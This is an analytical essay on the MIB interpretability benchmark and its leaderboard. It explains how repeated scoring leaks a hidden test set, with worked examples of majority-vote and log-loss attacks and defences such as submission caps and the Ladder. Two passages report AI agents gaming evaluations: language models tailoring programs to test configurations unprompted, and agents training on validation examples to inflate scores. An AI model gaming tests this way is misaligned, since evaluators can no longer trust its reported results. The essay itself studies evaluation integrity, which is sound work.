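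The two metrics also appear to come from different sets of circuits. For a single curve, the CMD can't be smaller than the distance between the CPR and 1, because

∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk ≥ |1 − ∫ f(C_k) dk|.

EAP-IG-inputs, a standard baseline, has a CPR of 1.85 on the names task in GPT-2 small. The same circuits would have a CMD of at least 0.85, but Arad and colleagues list 0.03. A method can get both figures by ranking connections in two ways. Putting connections that raise the right answer's score first gives a high CPR. Ranking connections by the size of their effect in either direction also keeps those that lower the score, so the circuit behaves more like the full model and has a lower CMD. A method near the top of both tables may therefore have used different circuits for each.

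When a visitor selects several tasks and models, the page calculates two summary columns. "Average" is the plain mean of the selected results. For "Score", the code first transforms each result x into

1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 1)))

and then takes the mean. A CPR of 1 becomes 0.5, a CPR of 2.43 becomes 0.95 and a CPR of 3.20 becomes 0.99, so an extreme result on one task can't dominate. The page applies the same formula to CMD, where lower is better and a perfect 0 becomes 0.12.

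The page sorts entries by "Average", which it leaves blank if any selected result is missing. Entries without an average go to the bottom, including most of the new methods, since few have results for every task and model.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 contest

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a contest on MIB between May and August 2025. Three teams entered eight circuit methods and one team entered two featurizers. Each team could also write a report of up to four pages describing its approach.

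In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble (P-Ens) averages the scores from three versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The sequential ensemble (S-Ens) uses one version's scores as the starting point for a slower method that learns which connections to keep. Hybrid-Ens averages the S-Ens scores with the three sets used in P-Ens.

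Another team, which included two of the organisers, worked on how to turn scores into a circuit. Its method recalculates the scores on resampled training data and discards connections that help the right answer in some samples and hurt it in others. It then reserves a fixed share of the circuit for connections that help, and uses integer linear programming, an optimisation technique, to choose all the connections at once. The third team entered IPE, the method that scores whole paths.

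Arad and colleagues list these CPR results for the three combinations of task and model that every listed entry covered, where higher is better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Results available, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 11 |
| EActP (baseline) | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 3 |
| P-Ens | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 3 |
| S-Ens | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 3 |
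| Hybrid-Ens | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 3 |
| Resampling and optimisation | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 9 |
| IPE | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3 |

Hybrid-Ens clearly beats EAP-IG-inputs on the names task in GPT-2 small. Its lead over EActP, which patches each connection directly instead of estimating the effect, is much smaller (2.43 to 2.30). The best entry beat the best baseline in five of the nine combinations of task and model that had at least one entry. The largest loss to a baseline was on MCQA in Llama-3.1 8B, where the only entry scored 1.22 and a baseline that ranks components instead of connections scored 1.87.

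CMD separates the leading methods much less. Hybrid-Ens had the best result on MCQA in Qwen, but it beat the best baseline by only 0.04 to 0.05.

The comparison with the baselines has a more basic problem. Arad and colleagues describe all these results as private-test scores, but their baseline figures are identical to the public-test figures in MIB's original paper. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since the private IOI prompts use different names, objects and templates. The organisers probably scored the new entries on the private prompts and copied the baselines from the earlier public results. If so, the figures of 2.43 and 1.85 come from different prompts, and some of the gap may reflect the prompts instead of the methods. Comparisons among the entries don't have this problem. The organisers could check by running the baselines on the private set and publishing both results.

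Another limitation is that 34 of the 55 places in the CPR table for the five listed entries are empty. Nobody submitted a result for ARC Challenge, and only one entry covered a model larger than Qwen, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The rules allowed partial entries, and Arad and colleagues suggest that some teams lacked the memory, running time or GPU access for the larger models. Hosted scoring doesn't remove the need for these resources, because entrants still have to find the circuits on their own machines.

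The leaderboard's sorting rule makes these gaps more important. If a visitor selects the names task and MCQA for all four models, Hybrid-Ens has no average and drops below a weak baseline that has every result but scored only 0.29 on the names task in GPT-2 small. If the visitor then removes Gemma and Llama, Hybrid-Ens moves to first place among the methods in the table above, with an average of 1.83 against 1.55 for EAP-IG-inputs (0.80 against 0.73 on the transformed scale).

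In the causal variable track, both entries extended the DAS baseline. One added a small neural network during training, and the other added only a simple non-linear function to DAS's rotation. Their largest gains were with Llama-3.1 8B on the questions about cities. The simpler entry averaged 84% for the continent, 70% for the country and 72% for the language, compared with 75%, 58% and 63% for DAS. The entry with the neural network scored about the same, so its extra flexibility doesn't explain the gain.

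These gains are on RAVEL, the one task for which Arad and colleagues list no separate private set. The improvements were smaller on tasks with a private set. For the position of the correct answer in MCQA, the flexible featurizer raised the average in Llama from 77% to 81%. For the carry in addition, the simpler featurizer scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS. The team submitted nothing for Gemma, ARC or the names task.

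### Results from outside the server

Arad and colleagues kept the leaderboard open after the contest. The 2025 file history of mib-bench's *leaderboard* shows a running page whose five contributors were still correcting variable names in the causal variable track. According to MIB's description, the page displays private-test scores. Researchers who use MIB in a paper don't have to submit there, however, and they have good reasons to work with the public data. They can test as many versions as they like, get results immediately and include models that the server doesn't support.

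Two listings on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, show how such papers can bypass the server. *Circuit localization on Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB)* includes a set of January 2026 results for Llama-3.1 8B that match MIB's original public-test figures, multiplied by 100. *Multiple-Choice Question Answering on Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) MCQA (standard)* has February 2026 results for a method called Circuit Fingerprint. Two of the three models are OPT-1.3B and Llama-3.2 1B, which aren't among MIB's models, so the researchers must have scored those circuits themselves. The hidden test set doesn't appear to have been used in either case, though two listings are too few to show how common this is.

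Self-scored results are also hard to compare with the leaderboard's. In the February listing, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.05 on MCQA in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, while Arad and colleagues report 0.08 for the same method, task and model. That difference is almost as large as the spread among the seven leading methods in their table. It could come from the choice of prompts or circuit sizes, or from small changes to the code. A paper that uses MIB's name should therefore state which test set it used and who ran the scorer.

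## How repeated scoring leaks a hidden test set

Every score a server returns depends on the hidden data, so it reveals a little about them. An entrant who uses earlier scores to decide what to submit next can gradually fit the hidden test set without ever seeing it. This is called adaptive overfitting, and the gains it produces on the test set vanish on new data.

### Leaked data, leaked scores and luck

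Contamination is a separate problem in which the test data themselves leak, for example into a language model's training text, so the model may have memorised the answers before its first submission. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, distinguishes "static" leakage, which comes from how organisers prepared the data, from "dynamic" leakage through the scores they return during a contest. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies AI systems that write programs and improve them in response to scores, and similarly distinguishes test questions leaking into the training data beforehand from information leaking during the search.

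Contamination and adaptive overfitting need different defences. Limiting submissions doesn't help with contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers can score well on its first submission. Adaptive overfitting can happen even when the data stay secret, because submitters can overfit using only the scores.

Luck is about as likely to raise a single score as to lower it, and it matters more on a small test. The highest of several scores, however, tends to be too high. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They tuned prompts for language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and found that the score used to pick the best prompt can overstate how well that prompt performs. Correcting for the selection sometimes changed whether a tuned prompt appeared to beat the default.

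The winner's curse occurs even when nobody learns from the scores. If a hundred teams each submit once and never look at the leaderboard, the top score will still tend to be too high. Adaptive overfitting can be much worse, because an entrant can combine information from many scores.

### What one score reveals

Suppose a contest has 50 hidden yes-or-no answers and reports the percentage an entrant got right. The entrant answers "yes" to everything and scores 54%, so 27 of the 50 answers are "yes". They then change only their first answer to "no". If the score falls to 52%, the correct answer is "yes", and if it rises to 56%, it is "no". After testing 49 answers this way, they can work out the last one from the original total. They can therefore find the whole answer key in 50 submissions without knowing the subject, which would take 25 weeks at MIB's limit of two submissions a week.

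Other scoring rules can leak faster. Whitehill's example uses the AUC, which is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive example received the higher prediction. An entrant predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 for four examples and gets an AUC of 0.75. That score is possible only if the first and third examples are positive and the others are negative. An AUC of 1 would have revealed less, since three different answer keys would produce it.

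This works because the test is tiny. Whitehill proved that the number of answer keys consistent with a given AUC grows exponentially with the number of examples, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Some individual answers may still leak on larger tests. If an entrant knows that a test has 45 negative and 55 positive examples and scores an AUC of 0.985, the seven examples with their lowest predictions must be negative and the 17 with their highest must be positive.

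### Submissions fixed in advance and submissions chosen from scores

The size of the problem depends on whether the entrant chooses submissions before or after seeing scores. Suppose an entrant prepares k submissions in advance and the server scores them all on n hidden examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for this case. The probability that any of the k scores differs from its true value by more than ε is at most

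2k · e^(−2ε²n)

A score's true value is the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k) / 2n). The largest error therefore grows roughly like √(log k / n), so it increases very slowly with k. MIB's limit allows 104 submissions a year. With that many submissions and 1,000 examples, all the scores are within 6.5 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence. Ten times as many submissions would raise this bound only to 7.3 points. With 104 submissions but only 50 examples, the bound is 29 points.

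This guarantee fails if the entrant chooses submissions after seeing scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies the general problem, in which an analyst repeatedly asks for the average of some quantity over a hidden sample of n examples. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions to keep the answers accurate. If later questions depend on earlier answers, and the host always returns the exact average, the sample may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions. An entrant who makes k adaptive submissions can therefore produce an error of about √(k / n).

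A counting argument helps explain the difference. With n yes-or-no results, a score can take n + 1 values, and the entrant may plan a different next submission for each one. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a plan for k submissions can lead to as many as (n + 1)^(k−1) different final submissions. The test set has to be representative for all of them, since the entrant could reach any one. The logarithm of that number is roughly k log n, so the bound grows with k instead of log k.

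Dwork and colleagues also show that one adaptive step is enough to produce a misleading result. An analyst can ask a long list of questions fixed in advance and get answers that are all close to the truth. The analyst can then use those answers to reconstruct most of the hidden sample and design one more question whose answer is badly wrong.

A host can partly prevent this by changing how it calculates scores. Dwork and colleagues show that adding random noise to the answers lets a host handle many more adaptive questions. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, works better still for leaderboards. But Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient procedure can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptively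 chosen questions about a hidden sample of n items. Their attacker recovers the sample one item at a time, using about n² questions for each. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) strengthened the result, and Blum and Hardt give the improved limit as about n².

At 104 submissions, MIB is far below these limits, since n² is 2,500 for a test of 50 examples and a million for a test of 1,000. Hardt and Ullman's attacker must also be able to ask almost any question about the hidden examples. With 104 submissions, the danger comes from simpler attacks that use exact scores.

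### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. In a slightly more efficient version, an entrant answers all n yes-or-no questions at random, submits the answers, and repeats this k times. About half the submissions score below 50%. Blum and Hardt's attacker discards these, but here the entrant reverses every answer in them, which turns a score of 48% into 52%. For each question, the entrant then takes the most common answer across the k resulting sets.

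The score of a random guess has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and on average it lies about 0.4/√n from 50%. After the reversals, each guess is therefore right on any particular question with probability 0.5 + 0.4/√n. Among k votes on that question, the expected number of correct votes is 0.4k/√n more than half. The standard deviation of that number is about √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8√(k/n), so the vote is right with probability

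Φ(0.8 √(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean.

With 1,000 questions, the guesses average 51.3% correct after the reversals. Each question gets 104 votes, of which 53.3 are expected to be correct, 1.3 more than half. The standard deviation is 5.1, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. With 50 questions, the guesses average 55.6% correct after the reversals, and the majority is right about 88% of the time. On new questions, the entrant would still get 50%.

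The formula's normal approximation is good enough even for a test of 50 questions, where calculating directly from the binomial distribution gives an average of about 87%. Individual attempts vary by around 4 points either way. The 88% figure understates the risk, however, because changing one answer at a time would reveal all 50 answers with fewer submissions. The vote is better for large tests. With 1,000 questions, changing one answer at a time would reveal only 103 answers in 104 submissions, and guessing the rest would give a score of about 55%.

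The vote's accuracy also grows much faster with k than the bound for submissions fixed in advance. With 1,000 questions, going from 104 to 1,040 submissions raises the vote's accuracy from 60% to 79%, but raises the bound by less than a point. The random guesses are fixed in advance, and their scores are all fairly accurate. Only the vote, the single adaptive submission, gets a misleading score.

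Rounding the scores doesn't help much. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works when the scores are off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. That is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 14 for 50. They also simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker saw only Kaggle-style scores, yet the final vote's error rate fell well below 50% on those 4,000 labels and stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000.

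### Attacks on real contests

Moritz Hardt applied the idea to the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest with a $3 million prize pool that ran from 2011 to 2013. Entrants had to predict how many days patients would spend in hospital. Because the answers are numbers rather than yes or no, Hardt's attack starts from two sets of predictions and mixes them by picking one of the two at random for each patient. The attacker submits many mixtures, keeps those that score better than the average of the two originals, and takes a majority vote among them on which prediction to use for each patient. In Hardt's simulation, about 700 submissions moved an entry from 146th place to sixth on the public leaderboard. One team in the real contest made 671 submissions.

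The real answers were secret, so Hardt simulated them. *The Leaderboard Problem*, the notebook with the code, fits a distribution of hospital stays to two numbers Kaggle had published: the score for predicting zero days for everyone, and the value of the best constant prediction. It seems to omit a square when using the first number, which would make the simulated stays rarer and longer than they should be. The notebook creates the two starting sets by adding random noise to the simulated answers, whereas a real entrant would have to build two good models that make quite different errors. The exact ranks are therefore uncertain, but the attack doesn't depend on these details.

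Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, attacked a live Kaggle contest in which entrants classified 512 cervical scans by giving a probability for each of three classes. Kaggle scored entries by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. An entrant can choose probabilities so that every possible combination of correct classes produces a different average.

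Whitehill illustrates this with two scans. For the first, the entrant chooses probabilities that would add 2, 1 or about 0.7 to the total loss, depending on which class is correct. For the second, the possible amounts are 8, 4 and about 0.02. If the server reports an average loss of 3, the total is 6. Only 2 + 4 gives 6, so the entrant knows the class of each scan.

In the contest, Whitehill tested up to six scans per submission and gave the remaining unknown scans equal probabilities for every class, which added a known amount to the loss. With three classes, six scans have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations, and the reported loss was precise enough to tell them apart. Kaggle allowed five submissions a day. After fewer than 100, Whitehill knew the classes of all 512 scans and had a perfect loss of 0.00000. This put the entry in fourth place out of 848, tied with several other perfect entries,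 although Whitehill had never trained a model on the scans.

The final ranking used a larger test set, three quarters of which had not been used for the earlier scores. Whitehill had no information about those scans and fell to 225th place. In simulations, a variant of the attack also worked when the server scored only part of the test set without revealing which part, as long as that part stayed the same.

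### Ordinary tuning leaks less

These attacks are deliberate, but most entrants use scores for much simpler purposes, such as choosing which of two versions to keep. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little sign of serious overfitting.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether AI agents overfit to a validation set when they score models on it repeatedly. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. They could see each model's score on the validation set but not the validation examples. Even after as many as several hundred attempts, performance on the validation set stayed close to performance on data the agents had never received scores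 for.

Their explanation is that the agents' successful strategies are simple. A second agent, which had the training data but no validation scores, could usually match the first agent's results from a 32-token description of its strategy, roughly two dozen words. A description that short can't contain the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples. In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

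The validation sets in the first experiment had at least 5,000 examples, while MIB's private MCQA set has 50. The same amount of tuning could do much more harm on a set that small.

### Why a vote doesn't work on circuits

The majority-vote attack requires an entrant to control every answer separately. MIB entrants submit a circuit or a featurizer instead of answers. The server applies the same circuit to every prompt, and the model's computations determine where it succeeds. An entrant who changes the circuit to improve the result on one private prompt therefore also changes the results on the others. The same is mostly true of a featurizer, at least a simple one such as a rotation.

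The attack also lacks a starting point here. Random circuits recover almost none of the model's behaviour, so a vote among them has nothing to amplify. The attack works on yes-or-no answers because random guesses are right half the time, and half of all sets of such guesses score slightly better than that.

A precise score is also less dangerous here than in Whitehill's contest. Faithfulness, like log loss, is an average of continuous values, so a score with many decimals could in principle reveal a lot. But to exploit this, Whitehill had to choose how much each scan would add to the total, which a MIB entrant can't do for prompts they have never seen.

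An entrant could still use voting to choose connections instead of answers. They might submit many versions of a good circuit, each with a random half of the doubtful connections, and keep the connections that appear most often in the high-scoring versions. This would largely select connections that help on all prompts of that type, which the entrant could find more easily on the public data, where they can run unlimited tests. Only the part of a connection's effect that is specific to the private prompts would count as overfitting.

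The names task is a partial exception, because its private prompts use different names, objects and sentence templates. If one circuit scores best on the public prompts and another scores best on the private ones, an entrant learns something about what the new templates require. They could then tune to the private scores and make improvements that would carry over to similar prompts. This would undermine the purpose of using new templates, even though it isn't overfitting to individual prompts.

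### The best of 104 circuits

Selection can still inflate the best score. Suppose an entrant uses a year's allowance on 104 featurizers that are all equally good and make independent errors. The highest of 104 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high. For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 7.1 points with 50 examples, which would inflate the best score by about 18 points. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 1.6 points and the inflation would be about 4 points.

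The inflation is smaller for accurate methods because their scores have less room to rise. If all 104 featurizers had a true accuracy of 90%, the best score on 50 examples would still average nearly 99%, an apparent gain of 9 points without any real progress.

| Situation, with 104 submissions | 50 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on yes-or-no answers | 38 points too high | 10 points too high |
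| Best of 104 independent entries, true accuracy 50% | 18 points too high | 4 points too high |

Real entries aren't independent, though. Two versions of a method usually succeed and fail on many of the same examples, and only the examples where they differ can make their scores differ. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average. Independent errors at the same accuracies would have given 62%.

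If the entries are equally accurate and all pairs are about equally similar, the inflation in the best-of-104 calculation is multiplied by the square root of the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected from independent entries. For the ImageNet classifiers, this factor is √(0.15 / 0.38) = 0.63, which would reduce the inflation from 2.5 standard errors to 1.6. At an accuracy near 50%, 1.6 standard errors is about 11 percentage points with 50 examples and 2.5 with 1,000.

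Versions of a single circuit-finding method are probably more alike than 66 classifiers from different research groups. At an accuracy near 50%, independent entries would agree on half of the examples. If two versions agreed on 90% instead, the inflation would be about 8 points or 1.8 points. An entrant who submits small variations of one method therefore gains less from luck than one who submits very different methods. The same holds for a whole leaderboard, where the top entry is the luckiest of everyone's submissions.

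The size of a test set matters more than the similarity of the models scored on it. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to measure the accuracy of 257,397 models to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, assuming that each model is 75.6% accurate and that nobody chose the models by looking at the scores. Accounting for the models' similarity raises that number about fourfold. With 1,000 examples, the margin of error for a single model with the same accuracy is 2.7 points.

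The same reasoning applies to the circuit scores CPR and CMD, but nobody can estimate the size of the effect without standard errors for them. The leading methods' CMDs often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, so if the standard error of a CMD were 0.01, choosing the best of many versions could be enough to reorder those methods.

### Featurizers and programs

The bound on overfitting that Bertran and colleagues use depends on how many different final submissions the hidden scores could have led to, not on the size of a circuit, which can involve thousands of connections. If an entrant builds 104 circuits from the training data and uses the private scores only to choose one, there are 104 possible final submissions, so the bound is the same as for 104 submissions fixed in advance.

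A non-linear featurizer gives an entrant more scope to overfit because it can respond very differently to different hidden vectors, and so treat some prompts differently from others. To exploit this on the private set, the entrant would have to know or guess which prompts are in it. An entrant with a list of likely prompts can use scores to check which ones the server uses, so contamination and adaptive overfitting can make each other worse.

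Submitted programs can leak even more. A program reads the hidden examples as it runs and can treat each one differently, so the entrant regains the control over individual answers that a circuit takes away. Entrants can also design submissions whose scores reveal specific facts about the hidden data, which is the kind of freedom attackers have in the proofs by Dwork and colleagues and by Hardt and Ullman. Even if the host blocks the network and hides the logs, the score can still leak information.

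Honest entrants may also use this freedom. *Gaming Without an Attacker* reports that when leading language models write programs to improve a score, they tailor the programs to the test configurations without being told to cheat. The position scripts that entrants upload to MIB's causal variable track are also programs, so they could be tailored in the same way.

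## Submission caps: what they limit and whether they are needed

Returning fewer scores is the simplest way to reduce leakage through them. MIB allows two submissions a week, not counting any that fail its format checks. In its call for entries, BlackboxNLP asks researchers to develop their methods on the public validation and test sets before they submit.

ImageNet's test server had the same limit in 2015, when a team from Baidu got around it by using at least 30 accounts. But researchers who study heavily reused test sets have mostly found less overfitting than the theory allows, even on sets with no cap, so it isn't obvious that a small interpretability benchmark needs a cap.

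### What a cap counts

A cap can apply to a person, a team or an account. In *About the submission limits*, zq1992 (2022) had to ask the organisers of a medical-imaging contest whether their limit of two submissions a week applied to each team or to each member. It applied to each team. A per-member limit would have allowed a team of five to make ten submissions a week.

MIB's leaderboard allows each Hugging Face account two submissions a week, so five colleagues with separate accounts could submit ten times. A Hugging Face leaderboard for language models instead counted each submission against the model's owner, no matter who submitted it. One developer hit the limit after submitting about three models in a week, because other people had also submitted the developer's models.

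The period over which a cap applies can cause confusion too. In *How exactly is the number of submissions counted ten times a week?*, Yrr asked AIcrowd why a contest phase with a limit of ten submissions a week had opened with only two available. AIcrowd replied that it counts everything submitted in the previous seven days. Yrr also saw teams with more than 60 submissions after two weeks, three times what the rule allowed, so the platform may not have enforced the limit properly.

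One submission can also return many scores. An MIB entrant can upload circuits for every model and task at once, so 104 submissions a year can produce 104 results for each model-task combination. MIB tests all four models on the names task, so that task's private prompts could contribute to 416 CPR scores and 416 CMD scores a year.

### A weekly rate without a total

DrivenData's *Problem description* for a contest on children's reading mentions two kinds of cap, one on the total number of submissions and one on their rate. MIB limits each account to two submissions a week, and its call for entries gives no lifetime total. MIB's 2025 contest lasted just over 11 weeks, enough for about 22 submissions from one account. The leaderboard stayed open afterwards, so one account could make 520 submissions in five years.

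How much this matters depends on how the entrant uses the submissions. If they are all equally good and have independent errors, the best score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high after 22 submissions, 2.5 after 104 and 3.0 after 520. Halving MIB's cap would lower the excess after a year only from 2.5 to 2.3 standard errors. A cap therefore does little to reduce the effect of luck unless it allows only a handful of submissions.

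Halving the cap does more against deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds one hidden answer per submission would find half as many. In attacks like the majority vote, the error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so halving the cap reduces the error by about 29%.

A cap on each user's submissions also doesn't limit the total across all users. The ARC Prize, a contest on abstract visual puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions in MIB, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Entrants can learn from one another's scores, especially when successful teams publish their methods, so a community can gradually adapt to a test set even if everyone follows the rules.

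MIB is a long way from that, with four teams in its 2025 contest. If it became more popular, the maintainers could limit the total number of submissions scored on the private set, as well as each account's submission rate, and replace the prompts after, say, a thousand scores. Writing new arithmetic prompts would take almost no work. Writing new names, objects and templates for the names task would take more.

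### Baidu and the ImageNet server

The ImageNet contest tested programs that recognise objects in photographs. Its limit of two submissions a week to the test server allowed about 48 between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. According to ImageNet (2015), a Baidu team submitted at least 200 times in that period, including more than 40 times in five days in March.

The organisers described two advantages that a team gains by testing many slightly different systems. The team can pick the one that happens to score best, and it can use test scores to decide which methods to develop further, a decision it should base on the training and validation data.

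Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, slightly below Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to The Register (2015). With 100,000 test images, the standard error of a rate near 4.6% is about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 systems were equally good and made independent errors, the best-scoring one would appear about 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google.

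But the best of 48 such systems would already appear about 0.15 points better. By this calculation, breaking the cap gained Baidu only 0.03 or 0.04 more points through luck, and probably less, since similar systems make similar errors. Using the test scores to guide research could have helped more, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing what the team changed after each score.

The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, more than five months after they began. They told the team that its results weren't directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to submit for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu then investigated and found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, as AIwire (2015) reported. The company dismissed a team member, citing "zero tolerance for such behaviour" in a statement quoted by the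 South China Morning Post.

MIB's cap has the same weakness, because opening another Hugging Face account takes little effort. Organisers can forbid multiple accounts, as DrivenData does, but they still have to detect them. ImageNet's organisers eventually connected 30 accounts to one team, partly because the volume was unusual. A team with three accounts and six submissions a week would be much harder to spot.

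### Attempts that readers never see

Even when entrants obey a cap, readers need to know how many attempts an entrant made to get a published score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when readers don't know this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena is only an analogy for MIB, since its users keep supplying new prompts and it has no hidden test set, but its entrants could select among scores in much the same way.

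Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately, publish the best result and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high. Readers who saw only that score could not correct for this.

Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. They also entered private variants of their own to measure the benefit of several attempts.

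"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Chatbot Arena publish every score and allow none to be withdrawn. It also proposed a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time for each company. For a research benchmark, publishing everything may be more useful than the limit, because readers could see the spread of a team's scores as well as the number of attempts. With only a cap, they would know just the maximum number of attempts the team could have made.

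The tables in Arad and colleagues' report on the 2025 MIB contest include five of the eight circuit methods, since they show only the top methods from each submission. If the private scores determined which methods were on top, the printed scores will be slightly inflated. MIB could easily print the scores for all eight, along with the number of times each team submitted.

### The Ladder

A host can also return less information about each submission instead of limiting the number of submissions. In the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's scoring rule, the host chooses a step size, for example 2 percentage points. If a new score beats the entrant's previous best by more than the step, the server rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

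Suppose an entrant's published best is 70%. The leaderboard returns 70% for a new version that scores 71% or 55%, and 74% for one that scores 73.1%. Many attacks rely on learning from small differences between versions, and this prevents it.

Blum and Hardt proved that the published best stays close to the true best, however the entrant chooses the submissions. For k submissions and n hidden examples, the error is at most of the order of

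(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't specify the constant in front. If it is 1, a year of submissions to MIB gives (11.55 / 1,000)^(1/3) = 0.23 for a test of 1,000 examples, or 23 percentage points. For 50 examples it gives (8.56 / 50)^(1/3) = 0.56.

Their full theorem contains no unknown constant, but it is even less reassuring. With 104 submissions, 95% confidence and the best possible step size, it guarantees an error of at most 33 points for 1,000 examples and 95 points for 50, and a 95-point bound is too loose to be of any use.

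Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version on their AI research agents. After each submission, the agent learned only whether its new model had beaten its previous best. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well on unseen data as agents that received exact scores, so apparently they mostly needed to know whether their score had improved.

Yes-or-no answers allow a better guarantee because they leave fewer possible histories. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so a history of 104 submissions whose seventh improvement is the latest depends only on when the other six occurred. There are about 1.4 billion possibilities. With exact scores on 1,000 yes-or-no examples, there could be about 10^309. Bertran and colleagues' bound for N histories is

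√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Sharing a 5% risk equally among seven improvements gives the last row of this table:

| Worst-case error with 104 submissions | 50 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, submissions fixed in advance | 29 points | 6.5 points |
| Ladder, short formula with a constant of 1 | 56 points | 23 points |
| Ladder, full theorem | 95 points | 33 points |
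| Yes-or-no answers, at most seven improvements | 52 points | 12 points |

These are worst cases, and actual errors are usually much smaller. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, scores on validation and unseen data differed by at most 1.9 points on the classification tasks. But those validation sets were large, and no scoring rule can make up for having only 50 examples. Blum and Hardt proved that any rule's worst-case error is at least on the order of √(log k / n), even when entrants fix their submissions in advance. With a constant of 1, that is 30 points for 50 examples and 7 points for 1,000.

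The Ladder is more useful when there are very many submissions. With 1,000 examples, increasing the number of submissions from 104 to 10,400 raises the short formula's result only from 23 to 25 points. The Ladder could therefore replace a cap on a large test set.

An attacker with unlimited submissions can still defeat the Ladder on a small test set. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, simulated a contest with about 40 leaderboard examples and 1,000 possible predictors, none of which were related to the answers. Their attacker submits a separate model for each predictor. The Ladder publishes a new score whenever a model beats the previous best, so the last published improvement identifies a predictor that happens to fit the hidden answers. The attacker keeps that predictor, tries adding each of the others to the model, and repeats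 the process.

After ten rounds, the model's mean squared error on the leaderboard was about 0.4. Its expected error on new data was about 1, no better than predicting the average every time. The attack requires nearly 10,000 submissions, which would take 96 years under MIB's cap of two a week, so the cap blocks this attack far more effectively than the Ladder does.

Using the Ladder for MIB would raise other problems. Blum and Hardt assume that a score is an average of per-example values between 0 and 1. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this description, but CPR and CMD don't. Chaibub Neto and colleagues adapted the Ladder to other metrics by using a bootstrap to decide whether an improvement is large enough.

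The Ladder also suits contests better than research. Contest organizers need to know who is winning, so they can ignore a submission that fails to beat the entrant's best. MIB's users also want to know which methods do badly. If a team tests two very different methods and the second scores lower, the Ladder repeats the first score, and users lose a useful negative result.

### Other ways to reveal less

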